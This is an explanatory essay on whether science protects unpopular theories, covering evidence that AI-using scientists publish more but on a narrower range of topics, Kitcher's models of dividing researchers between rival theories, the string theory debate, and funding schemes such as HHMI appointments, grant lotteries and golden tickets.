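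Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Among scientists who went on to lead projects, AI users did so 1.37 years earlier. The advantage in papers and citations remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers, but they say they cannot fully establish that AI caused it.

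To measure the range of topics, the researchers placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then calculated how wide an area a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63 percent less than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields. AI papers were concentrated on topics with plentiful data. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

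Hao and colleagues warn that concentrating attention in this way could leave science fixed on "local maxima of scientific explanation and prediction". Their figures show that AI papers cover less ground than other papers, but not that science as a whole has contracted. A cluster of AI papers on one popular problem would narrow a field only if the people who wrote them gave up more varied work to do so. Most of the data also predate large language models, and the evidence on those is preliminary.

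### Crowded theories and worse theories

*Science advances one funeral at a time* lists Alfred Wegener and Barry Marshall among scientists whose correct ideas the establishment resisted, and presents such stories as typical of how science rewards safe work. One commenter objects that scientists in several of the essay's examples accepted the new idea within their own lifetimes, once the evidence was strong. Another says that for each such story there are several in which experts rightly dismissed an exciting claim.

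None of the publication studies can settle whether a field was stuck on a worse theory, because none measures how the dominant theory compared with its rivals. Citations would concentrate on a few papers about plate tectonics as readily as on a few about land bridges. Azoulay and colleagues say that the newcomers' results need not contradict the field's earlier beliefs. A field whose leader was right could also look more active after the leader's death, if newcomers brought better methods to the same theory.

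Testing whether crowding protects worse theories requires a separate judgement of which theory was better, like the one randomized trials eventually provided for breast surgery. Radomski and colleagues could interpret their count of papers on ulcers partly because doctors now know that a bacterium causes most ulcers. Running the same test on Azoulay and colleagues' data would mean working out, for each of 3,076 subfields, which of the ideas competing when the leader died have since held up.

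## The argument for pursuing theories most experts reject

Scientists have to choose projects without waiting decades to find out which theory is better, so any case for working on unpopular theories has to rest on what they can know when they choose. The oldest version of that case was not specific to science.

### From Mill to Feyerabend

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that societies should let people defend unpopular opinions. *No alternative to proliferation* (Oriti, 2017) sets out Mill's four reasons. A rejected opinion may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth, which comes out only when people argue about it. A wholly true opinion turns into a prejudice when nobody challenges it, because people forget the reasons for it. They also stop fully understanding it, since part of understanding a claim is knowing what it rules out.

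Research costs far more than the free discussion Mill was defending, so scientists need a further reason to work on a theory they think is wrong. The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in the 1960s and 1970s that rival theories help scientists test the theory they accept. Somebody who takes a rival theory seriously may think of an experiment that nobody else would, or may notice that it predicts a small discrepancy everyone else ignores. Bell arrived at his theorem in much this way, through his interest in Bohm's unpopular theory.

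Feyerabend's principle of proliferation is that scientists should keep developing alternatives even when the accepted theory is doing well. He paired it with a principle of tenacity, which allows scientists to stick with a promising theory despite its difficulties. Oriti thinks a field needs both, because tenacity without alternatives becomes dogmatism. But neither principle specifies how many people should work on the alternatives.

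### Ten scientists and two theories

Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) treated this as a problem of allocating workers. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 chemists had abandoned that theory for Antoine Lavoisier's, in which burning things combine with oxygen. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist had always worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would have switched as soon as the news spread. Anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some people working on each theory both before and after noon.

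For an invented example, suppose that ten scientists are looking for a cure that only the right theory can lead them to. Experts think the favoured theory is 80 percent likely to be right and its rival 20 percent. People who work on the wrong theory never find the cure. People who work on the right one may miss it, but each added worker multiplies the chance of missing it by $m$. If $n$ scientists work on the favourite, the field's chance of success is

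$$P(n) = 0.8\,(1-m^{n}) + 0.2\,(1-m^{10-n})$$

| On the favourite | On the rival | Each worker halves the chance of missing ($m=0.5$) | Each worker cuts it by a tenth ($m=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 79.9% | 52.1% |
| 9 | 1 | 89.8% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 94.7% | 49.4% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.5% | 44.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% | 41.0% |

Suppose ten researchers are divided between a favoured theory with an 80% chance of being right and a rival with a 20% chance. If each person working on the correct theory halves the chance of missing it, the tenth person on the favourite adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the field's chance of success, but would add ten points by working on the rival instead. The best split is six on the favourite and four on the rival, even though everyone agrees that the rival is probably wrong. If each person cuts the chance of missing by only a tenth, the tenth person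 on the favourite adds 3.1 points and the first on the rival adds 2, so the field does best to put everyone on the favourite.

Kitcher's general rule is that dividing the work pays if

$$\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 < kN$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two theories' chances, $N$ is the number of workers and $k$ measures how quickly extra workers help ($m = e^{-k}$). In the example the left side is 1.39. The right side is 6.9 in the fast case and 1.05 in the slow one. The right side grows with the size of the field, so even in the slow case a field of fifteen should move one person to the rival. A field of thirty should move about eight, which raises its chance of success from 77 to 84 percent. Hedging therefore pays when the favoured theory already has most of the people it can use.

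Shaw (2018), in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, objects that such models assume we can predict what future research will contain. In the fast case, however, the best split doesn't depend much on the odds. The field should put three people on the rival if its chance is 5 percent and five if it is 50 percent. Shaw's objection matters more for the estimate of $k$, how quickly extra workers help, which nobody has measured for a real field. If a field split its workers six and four when progress was slow, it would cut its chance of success from 52 to 44 percent.

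Kitcher also considered research that needs a critical mass. He used an S-shaped curve on which, if four people are enough to develop a theory fully, one person achieves only 16 percent of what the four would, and two achieve half. In such a field, having one scientist work on an unpopular theory as a hedge would do little good.

### Why individuals explore too little

Kitcher's high-minded scientists want to follow the theory or method most likely to be right, so they all choose the same one. The forum essay *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor* objects that this misdescribes people who care about truth. It compares the choice to an election with half the votes uncounted, when nobody sensible would commit to the candidate who is slightly ahead, and argues that a truth-seeker would want to explore both theories. The disagreement is partly about what a truth-seeker wants.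 Kitcher accepts that scientists who care whether the whole community finds the truth would volunteer for the weaker theory, but he thinks this requires more altruism than philosophers usually include in rationality.

Even scientists who see the value of exploring have a reason to leave it to others. Suppose a scientist who tries out a doubtful theory loses 3 points' worth of work but produces information worth 1 point to each of ten scientists, including her. The field as a whole would gain 7 points, but she would lose 2, so she waits for somebody else to do it. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, describe this as a weakness of science without institutional control, and conclude from their simulations that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve the results.

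Economists have studied the same problem as a game between people who can all see each other's results. Cripps, Keller and Rady showed in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* that players free-ride on each other's results and so experiment less than is efficient, in every equilibrium where their choices depend only on their current beliefs about the risky option. But in Li's (2021) model in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, other people's discoveries make better innovations available sooner, which gives each innovator more reason to explore and can substantially reduce free-riding. *Exploit or Explore?* estimates that a group of large scientific labs explored extensively. That counts against the idea that scientists hardly explore, though a lab could explore extensively within one theory without ever working on its rival.

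The way new labs form can also make a field more cautious. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 labs, each equally likely to start out conservative or risk-taking. Conservative labs succeeded 80 percent of the time and earned one point of credit per success. Risk-taking labs earned more per success but succeeded less often, and some never succeeded. In each round, the oldest lab in a random sample closed, and a student from the lab with the most credit in another sample founded a new one.

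The simulation often favoured risk-taking. When a risky success was worth 10 points, risk-taking labs earned an average of about 0.5 points a round and conservative labs 0.8, yet each type took over the field equally often because only the most successful labs placed students. The best risk-taking labs succeeded about 18 percent of the time, earning 1.8 points a round. More competition for posts helped risk-takers further, although it is commonly thought to make scientists more cautious.

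In O'Connor's model, conservative labs tended to win when risk-takers could not pass on their success. A student can repeat a routine method, but a student whose supervisor had one brilliant idea needs a new one. When a risky success was worth 7 points, risk-taking spread if students inherited their supervisor's success rate and usually lost out if they had to start afresh. The model doesn't show how scientists choose projects, and O'Connor offers it only as a possible explanation of conservatism. A lab that pursues a rejected theory may also fare worse than the simulated risk-takers, because reviewers can refuse it credit even when its experiments work.

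### What the pursuit of credit can correct

Kitcher thought that less noble motives could partly solve this problem. Suppose the ten scientists in the example want only the prize for finding the cure, and everyone on the successful theory has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten work on the favourite, each has about an 8 percent chance. Anyone who moves alone to the rival has a 10 percent chance in the fast case, so somebody moves. A second person would have only a 7.5 percent chance there, so nobody follows. With nine scientists on the favourite and one on the rival, the field has a 90 percent chance of success, which is better than the high-minded scientists' 80 percent but below the possible 97.5 percent.

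In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens used similar reasoning to explain why science gives the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, however close the others were. He treats such rules as a way to spread effort across research programmes for the benefit of society. One scheme he considered rewards each scientist for how much she adds to her project's chance of success. In the fast case, a split of six on the favourite and four on the rival is stable under this scheme, because the last person to join each project adds 1.25 points and would add only half as much by switching. According to Strevens, the priority rule gets close to the best allocation.

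These results assume that scientists know what everybody else is working on. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, dropped the assumption. They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a surface and let each see only the people within a certain distance. The scientists chose between two projects with equal payoffs and equal chances of success, but one needed more people. When everybody could see everybody, the scientists divided themselves well between the projects. When each could see a little over a third of the surface, most chose the easier project. When each could see less than about an eighth, nobody worked on the harder one.

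Credit is also less concentrated on the winner than it would be under a strict priority rule. Stein (2021), in work with Ryan Hill, compared winners and losers of races to publish the same discovery in structural biology. Teams that lost were only 2.5 percent less likely to publish and received 20 percent fewer citations. This is better for the losers, but it weakens the incentive to leave a crowded subject, because a team that comes second there still gets much of the credit.

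Kitcher identified another limit, which arises when a theory needs a critical mass of researchers. One prize-seeker who switches to it achieves too little to make the move worthwhile, so the whole field can stay on the favourite. Suppose the favourite has a 70 percent chance of success and the rival 30 percent, and four people can fully develop either. Someone who switches alone has a 4.7 percent chance of the prize, compared with 7 percent for staying. If a lab of three switches together, each member has an 8.4 percent chance. Kitcher concludes that a field may benefit from laboratory heads who can take their students with them, though this also exposes the students to a risk they did not choose.

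### String theory and the missing alternatives

Physicists have debated these questions in their work on quantum gravity, the unfinished attempt to combine gravity with quantum mechanics. The best-known candidate is string theory, in which particles are tiny vibrating strings. Experiments can't yet test it, so its supporters rely on other kinds of evidence. The philosopher Richard Dawid has argued that one kind is the absence of alternatives. He argues that a theory is more likely to be true if scientists have looked hard for another that solves the same problem and found none.

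Failing to find alternatives to a theory is good evidence for it if the search was thorough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either one or five possible theories fit what physicists know, with even odds, and that one of them is right. If there are five, each is equally likely to be right, so the theory physicists already have starts with a 60 percent chance overall. Now suppose a search finds no alternatives. If it had an 80 percent chance of finding at least one of the other four if they exist, Bayes' rule raises the theory's chance to 87 percent. If only a few people looked, and that chance was 10 percent, the theory's chance rises only to 62 percent.

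Oriti, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, denies that physicists have ever been in the position Dawid describes, because several other approaches exist, though they are less developed. Some physicists exclude these by definition, for instance by requiring that a theory of quantum gravity also unify all the forces, which Oriti doesn't think it needs to do. Others dismiss them as immature, which may only show that few people have worked on them. So when physicists say there is no alternative, they are repeating a judgement they have already made on other grounds, and repeating it makes people less likely to develop the alternatives. Oriti also cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford's point that scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine theories that later proved to fit the evidence they already had.

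The physicist Lee Smolin complained in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that string theorists had become so dominant in American universities that young physicists who worked on anything else struggled to find jobs. Smolin helped develop a rival theory and so had an interest in the outcome. But if the complaint is right, it weakens Dawid's argument, because failing to find alternatives is weak evidence that none exist when few people are hired to look for them.

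Oriti is right that physicists must build alternatives before they can compare them, but the principle of developing as many as possible sets no limit on the number. Kitcher's calculation does, because each person who leaves the favourite theory reduces its chance of success. In quantum gravity, working on alternatives probably takes little away from the favourite, since theorists need little equipment and a few more on a theory that already has many followers would be unlikely to change its prospects. This supports continuing to work on several approaches, but it doesn't make any of them more likely to be true than string theory.

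### What hedging costs

Most rejected theories deserve to be rejected, and a field usually has several rivals to consider. Suppose the 20 percent chance that the favourite is wrong is spread evenly over twenty rivals, at 1 percent each. In the fast case, the best split of the ten scientists is seven on the favourite and one on each of three rivals, which gives an 80.9 percent chance of success. That is one point better than ignoring the rivals, whereas the gain was more than seventeen points with a single rival. The value of pursuing rivals therefore depends heavily on having some way to pick out the promising ones.

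Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, accept that fields need a period of disagreement, but point out that working on worse theories takes time and money. Changing topics is also expensive for labs, because their equipment and training are suited to their current work. They therefore suggest that a few labs specialise in the less promising theories, so that no lab has to keep switching.

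Disagreement also delays action, which can cost more than research money. Kitcher's model of a choice between two theories gives a community a benefit $u_1$ if everyone works on the true one and a loss of the same size if everyone works on the false one. If the community divides, it gets a smaller benefit $u_2$ if the dispute is resolved, and nothing otherwise. With enough people to develop both theories, dividing is better when

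$$p\,u_2 > (q_1-q_2)\,u_1$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two theories' chances of being true and $p$ is the chance that the true one overcomes its problems. If $u_2$ is 90 percent of $u_1$ and the odds are 51 to 49, dividing pays as long as $p$ is above about 2 percent. At 80 to 20, $p$ has to be above 67 percent. People who need to act on a theory at once should therefore be slower to split over an unlikely rival. But the model gives a divided community no benefit until the dispute ends, which exaggerates the cost wherever people can go on using the favoured theory while a few researchers test the other.

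Medicine is the hardest case, because testing a theory can mean giving patients a treatment that most doctors think is worse. Under the principle of equipoise, doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. This limits how doctors may pursue an unpopular theory, but research on one often starts without putting patients at risk. Repeating Palmer's study with a silver stain, for example, would not have changed anyone's treatment. The rule can also keep a bad standard treatment in use if doctors are too sure of it, as many breast surgeons were.

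Companies can exploit disagreement too. Wu and O'Connor describe how tobacco interests paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. Asbestos does harm the lungs, so such research could be accurate and still mislead people about cigarettes. A company can also fund honest scientists who already use methods that favour its product. In simulations by Wu, groups that used everyone's findings but withheld their own reached true beliefs more often than the scientists who shared. Wu and O'Connor therefore want companies to be required to share their results.

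Research on an unpopular theory can be a legitimate hedge against the accepted theory being wrong, but it should be possible to end. Its supporters can agree in advance what result would count against the theory, publish whatever they find, and accept that the public acts on the best-supported view in the meantime. The tobacco industry benefited from doubt about the harms of smoking because governments delayed action, but a government can tax cigarettes while scientists investigate other causes of lung disease.

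### Telling a neglected theory from a dead one

One sign that a theory is dead is that it has failed after a fair trial. Kitcher counts a dispute as settled when one theory has overcome its problems and the other has not, despite enough people working on it. Phlogiston had a fair trial, since nearly every chemist in Europe accepted it at first. The bacterial theory of ulcers had not had one in 1954, because the best-known study that found no bacteria had used an unsuitable stain.

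Another sign is whether the objections that led experts to reject the theory still hold. By 1936 the account of the Earth's crust that American geologists had used against continental drift had failed, yet few of them reconsidered drift. A field could check this with little effort by reviewing, every decade or so, whether its reasons for rejecting the main rival theories still hold.

Progress is harder to judge. Oriti suggests adjusting a theory's rate of development for the people, time and money it has received. For example, two researchers who solve one problem a year solve more per person than 200 who solve twenty. This corrects for the dominant theory's advantage in resources, but it favours new theories, whose early problems tend to be the easiest. To be useful, the measure needs a longer record and evidence that other scientists care about the problems solved.

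Oriti would also count it against a theory if its supporters repeatedly failed to connect it with observation. Feyerabend refused to set a time limit, because a theory may need breathing space at any stage of its development. Continental drift gives him some support, since it made little progress in the 1940s and revived soon afterwards. But a field doesn't need to fund work on every stalled theory for ever. Du Toit's book and Holmes's mechanism were still in print, and keeping good records of a theory costs far less than paying people to work on it. A field can stop work on a theory and still reconsider it if somebody invents a relevant instrument or finds unexpected data.

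### Betting on a theory without believing it

Kitcher thinks that distinguishing belief from pursuit does not remove the problem by itself. The distinction allows scientists to all believe the better theory while some of them work on the other. But someone working alone who wants true beliefs has little reason to develop a theory she thinks is false. She has a reason only because other people are already working on the favourite. In the example, the scientist who moves to the rival can still believe it has only a 20 percent chance, and her colleagues can agree with her about every number.

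Betting on a theory differs from the stubbornness that preserves transient diversity in Zollman's simulations, because a stubborn scientist may not know when to stop. Someone who treats the theory as a bet can report bad results without embarrassment and give it up when the odds fall too far. She can also tell doctors to keep using the standard treatment, since she never claimed to have a better one.

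In practice, many of the people who kept rejected theories alive believed in them. Du Toit was convinced that the continents had moved, and it may be hard to spend ten years on an idea one expects to fail. A field can use the work of such people without sharing their confidence, as long as it judges their results by the usual standards. It can also reduce the risk for scientists who would pursue a rival theory without believing in it. A scientist who works on a rival theory takes most of the risk, while the whole field gains protection in case the accepted theory is wrong, so Wu and O'Connor suggest that the field may owe her some compensation.

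## Funding schemes meant to protect unpopular research

Research funders are better placed than anyone else to pay scientists for taking risks that could benefit their field. Wu and O'Connor count funders who coordinate research topics among the most promising remedies, because individual scientists have little reason to explore enough. But most funders choose projects by asking experts to score proposals, which is awkward when the aim is to support theories most experts reject.

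### How reviewers score novel proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, chosen at random from 150, for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the PubMed catalogue.

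The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for topic, format and the author's record. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, and a little novelty raised scores.

The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but not novelty, and without the adjustments the gap shrinks to 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. The adjusted figure also rests on only 689 of the 2,130 scores, or about 50 proposals. Boudreau and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the most novel proposals were worse on average. But Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a review of 105 studies in which the clearest documented effect of grant review was also a bias against innovative work.

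The experiment's result about expertise is firmer because it rests on the random assignment. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did. This doesn't fit a simple picture of experts favouring their own kind, as in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, but a reviewer can work on the same subject as a proposal without sharing its theory. A researcher who blames amyloid for Alzheimer's disease and one who blames a virus would both count as close to a proposal on either theory.

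Reviewers may also mark down unpopular ideas without being biased. In *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research while ex ante review discourages it* (2021), Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom compare review of proposals before the work is done with review of results afterwards. As an invented example, suppose that a result is worth as much as it changes the field's mind, and that a scientist proposes a decisive test of a hypothesis that her field thinks 10 percent likely and she thinks 60 percent likely. If the hypothesis is true, the field's confidence will rise by 90 points, and if it is false, confidence will fall by 10. She therefore expects an average change of 58 points, while a panel that shares the field's view expects 18.

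| Project | Change in opinion that reviewers expect | Change that the scientist expects |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the unpopular hypothesis | 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 | 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10 = 58 |
| Test of a question on which everyone is evenly split | 50 | 50 |

The reviewers prefer the evenly split question, while the scientist prefers the unpopular one, provided that colleagues will judge her on what she finds. Most scientists need projects that satisfy both the reviewers and their colleagues, so the reviewers' preference limits what they can attempt. The reviewers are right to prefer the evenly split question if the field is right about the 10 percent. If the scientist were judged only on her results, she would bear the consequences of being wrong.

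### Long grants to people

A funder can apply this idea by paying a scientist in advance, without approving her projects, and judging the results years later. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, does roughly this. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared its investigators with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants. (Azoulay and Graff Zivin also worked on the later study of what happens when leading scientists die.)

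"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" opens with the example of Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop that project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the result. If the project had failed during the grant period, he would probably have lost his funding.

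HHMI appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction freely, and gives those it drops two more years of funding. NIH grants typically run for three to five years and pay for specified projects. HHMI's first review is also lenient, ending 15.5 percent of appointments compared with 28.3 percent at the second. A scientist's recent achievements predicted renewal only at the second review.

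Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, with a group drawn from 393 winners of early-career prizes. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the investigators in earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding and other characteristics. The HHMI investigators went on to publish 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their earlier work. The gap in output opened only after four or five years.

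The HHMI investigators had more failures as well as more successes, which is what one would expect if the appointments encouraged risk. This pattern is harder to explain if HHMI simply picked people who were about to do well. But the appointments were not random, and a good selection panel might spot scientists who are about to branch out. HHMI investigators also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the NIH group. The blogger behind Nintil suspects that the effect is too large to be true and doubts that the scheme would work on a larger scale.

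Gross and Bergstrom identified a reason for that doubt in a 2024 model. A funder can't easily tell whether a project failed because it was bold or because the scientist did little work, so rewards that make people work hard also push them towards safe projects. HHMI can be lenient because it appoints people who have already proved themselves, but this also makes it a poor source of support for unpopular theories. Universities nominate the candidates, and an earlier highly cited paper greatly improves their chances. The scheme would suit an established scientist who wants to try something odd, but somebody who had spent ten years on a theory that colleagues ignored would struggle to get in.

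### Lotteries

The case for funding lotteries is based on the observation that panels can't reliably rank proposals near the cut-off. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, 59 percent of which could have been rejected if different reviewers had been chosen. Supporters argue that if luck already decides many cases, funders may as well draw lots openly and give unusual proposals the same chance as safe ones.

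Shahar Avin's *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2019) compared peer review with partly random funding by adding a funding body to a simulated landscape of research projects like Weisberg and Muldoon's. The schemes with a random element clearly did better when the landscape was large. The simulated reviewers could judge only projects near explored ground, so they kept funding those, while a lottery also funded some further out.

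In practice, funders use lotteries cautiously. New Zealand's Health Research Council began drawing lots in 2015, according to *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, published by the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), but the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, notes that the draw settled only three to eleven grants a year. The SNSF uses lots to separate equally rated proposals, which affected 9 of 278 proposals in the March 2021 round.

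The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" programme for risky ideas awarded 183 grants between 2013 and 2021. From 2017, a jury that did not know the applicants' names sorted a shortlist into top proposals, proposals good enough for a lottery, and the rest. The top proposals got grants, and the lottery drew further winners from the first two groups. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), which summarises a talk by one of the foundation's programme directors, reports that the jury's choices and the lottery winners had very similar publications, patents and effects on careers. The lottery also brought in more early-career researchers, more women and more small subjects. This suggests that the jury's choices among good proposals added little, although with so few projects a moderate difference could go unnoticed.

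In 2022 the British Academy, the UK's national body for the humanities and social sciences, switched its small research grants to a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check. About 60 percent pass. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose from around 600 a round to more than 1,100, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11 to 17 percent. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two other British Academy programmes that kept ordinary review, and found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers.

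So a lottery can change who applies. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a wider pool of applicants may bring a wider range of ideas, but did not test this. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because grants last up to two years and it cannot yet judge the research.

### The Austrian evaluation

The most detailed evidence on novelty comes from Austria, where the national science fund's 1000 Ideas programme pays up to €175,000 over two years for risky projects. Reviewers see anonymous proposals, and a lottery decides some of the awards. In *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*, Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants and tracked their publications. They found that winners' work became more novel after the award than unsuccessful applicants' work did. Under the lottery, success also depended less on an applicant's past citations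 and more on signs of novelty. They treat the lottery finding as tentative because few proposals reached the draw.

The citation results of the programme's winners also varied more than those of scientists on the fund's standard grants, as one would hope if the programme funds risky research. Vingre and colleagues measured this variation as a standard deviation, after adjusting for each author's usual citation level.

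| | Standard programme | 1000 Ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Funded applicants | 2.45 | 3.01 |
| Unfunded applicants | 2.52 | 2.97 |

The wider spread in funded applicants' results has been attributed to the programme's funding conditions, because the difference is statistically significant among funded applicants but not among unfunded ones. But the two differences are similar in size, 0.56 and 0.45, so the programme may mostly attract people whose results vary more, whether or not they win funding.

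In the same survey, about two-thirds of winners and about two-thirds of unsuccessful applicants agreed that their project challenged core assumptions in their field. By the applicants' own account, then, the selection neither favoured nor weeded out such projects. Only 19 percent of winners strongly agreed that their findings had contradicted established theories or were likely to. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research*, a later article on the evaluation, reports that about a quarter of winners said their projects had failed to meet their original aims.

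### Lone supporters and programme directors

A lottery after a quality check helps an unpopular proposal only if reviewers think it good enough to enter. Ruth Itzhaki's application to study a viral cause of Alzheimer's, which only one reviewer supported, would probably not have qualified. Some funders use golden tickets, which let one reviewer save a proposal that the others would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer one golden ticket per round since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. In one Swiss call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals would have been candidates for a golden ticket, because at least one reviewer had rated them above the funding line.

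No funder has published results for the proposals it rejected, so Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Many later appeared elsewhere and were cited. Wang ranked the papers by how far the highest review score exceeded the second highest, adjusting for the average score. The top-ranked papers were cited about as much as papers drawn at random. The rejected papers with the best average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points in citations.

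Wang's result weakens the claim that a lone supporter sees quality that others miss. It is weaker evidence about neglected theories, because citations in the first few years reflect what a field already finds interesting. A good paper on continental drift in 1940 would have looked like a poor choice by that measure. Wang also studied finished papers rather than proposals, and a reviewer who can use only one ticket may choose more carefully than their scores suggest.

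Another approach is to let one person choose the whole portfolio. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for risky energy research, programme directors can overrule reviewers. Wang cites a 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney, which found that directors tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about, with no significant loss in short-term performance. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began work in 2023, also relies on programme directors. They set a goal, fund several teams to pursue it, and can stop projects that are going badly.

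A rival theory may need several groups working on it at once, and under this arrangement a director could fund them all. A lottery can't do this, because it picks proposals one at a time and scatters small grants across subjects. But the arrangement depends on the director's judgement, and a director who shares the field's opinion won't protect unpopular research. It is too early to compare ARIA's results with those of ordinary grants, because the HHMI investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead.

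### Whether any scheme has moved a field

None of these evaluations tested whether a scheme had helped a field leave a worse theory. They recorded citations, new keyword combinations, follow-on grants and the kinds of people who applied. A project can do well on all of these measures while staying within the dominant theory.

Measuring directly whether these schemes help to overturn worse theories may be impossible. Suppose, generously, that one grant in 200 for unconventional work eventually does so, and that a better scheme would double the rate. A funder would need about 4,700 grants under each scheme to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The Volkswagen Foundation awarded 183 in eight years. As with the publication studies, someone would also have to judge which theory was better.

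Funders could more easily find out whether their money keeps unpopular research going. Boudreau and colleagues cite an older estimate that scientists give up between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. A funder could record which incoming proposals contradict the leading theory in their field, then check five or ten years later whether anyone is still working on those ideas. If it awards grants by lottery, it can fairly compare winners with losers from the same draw, because only chance separates them.
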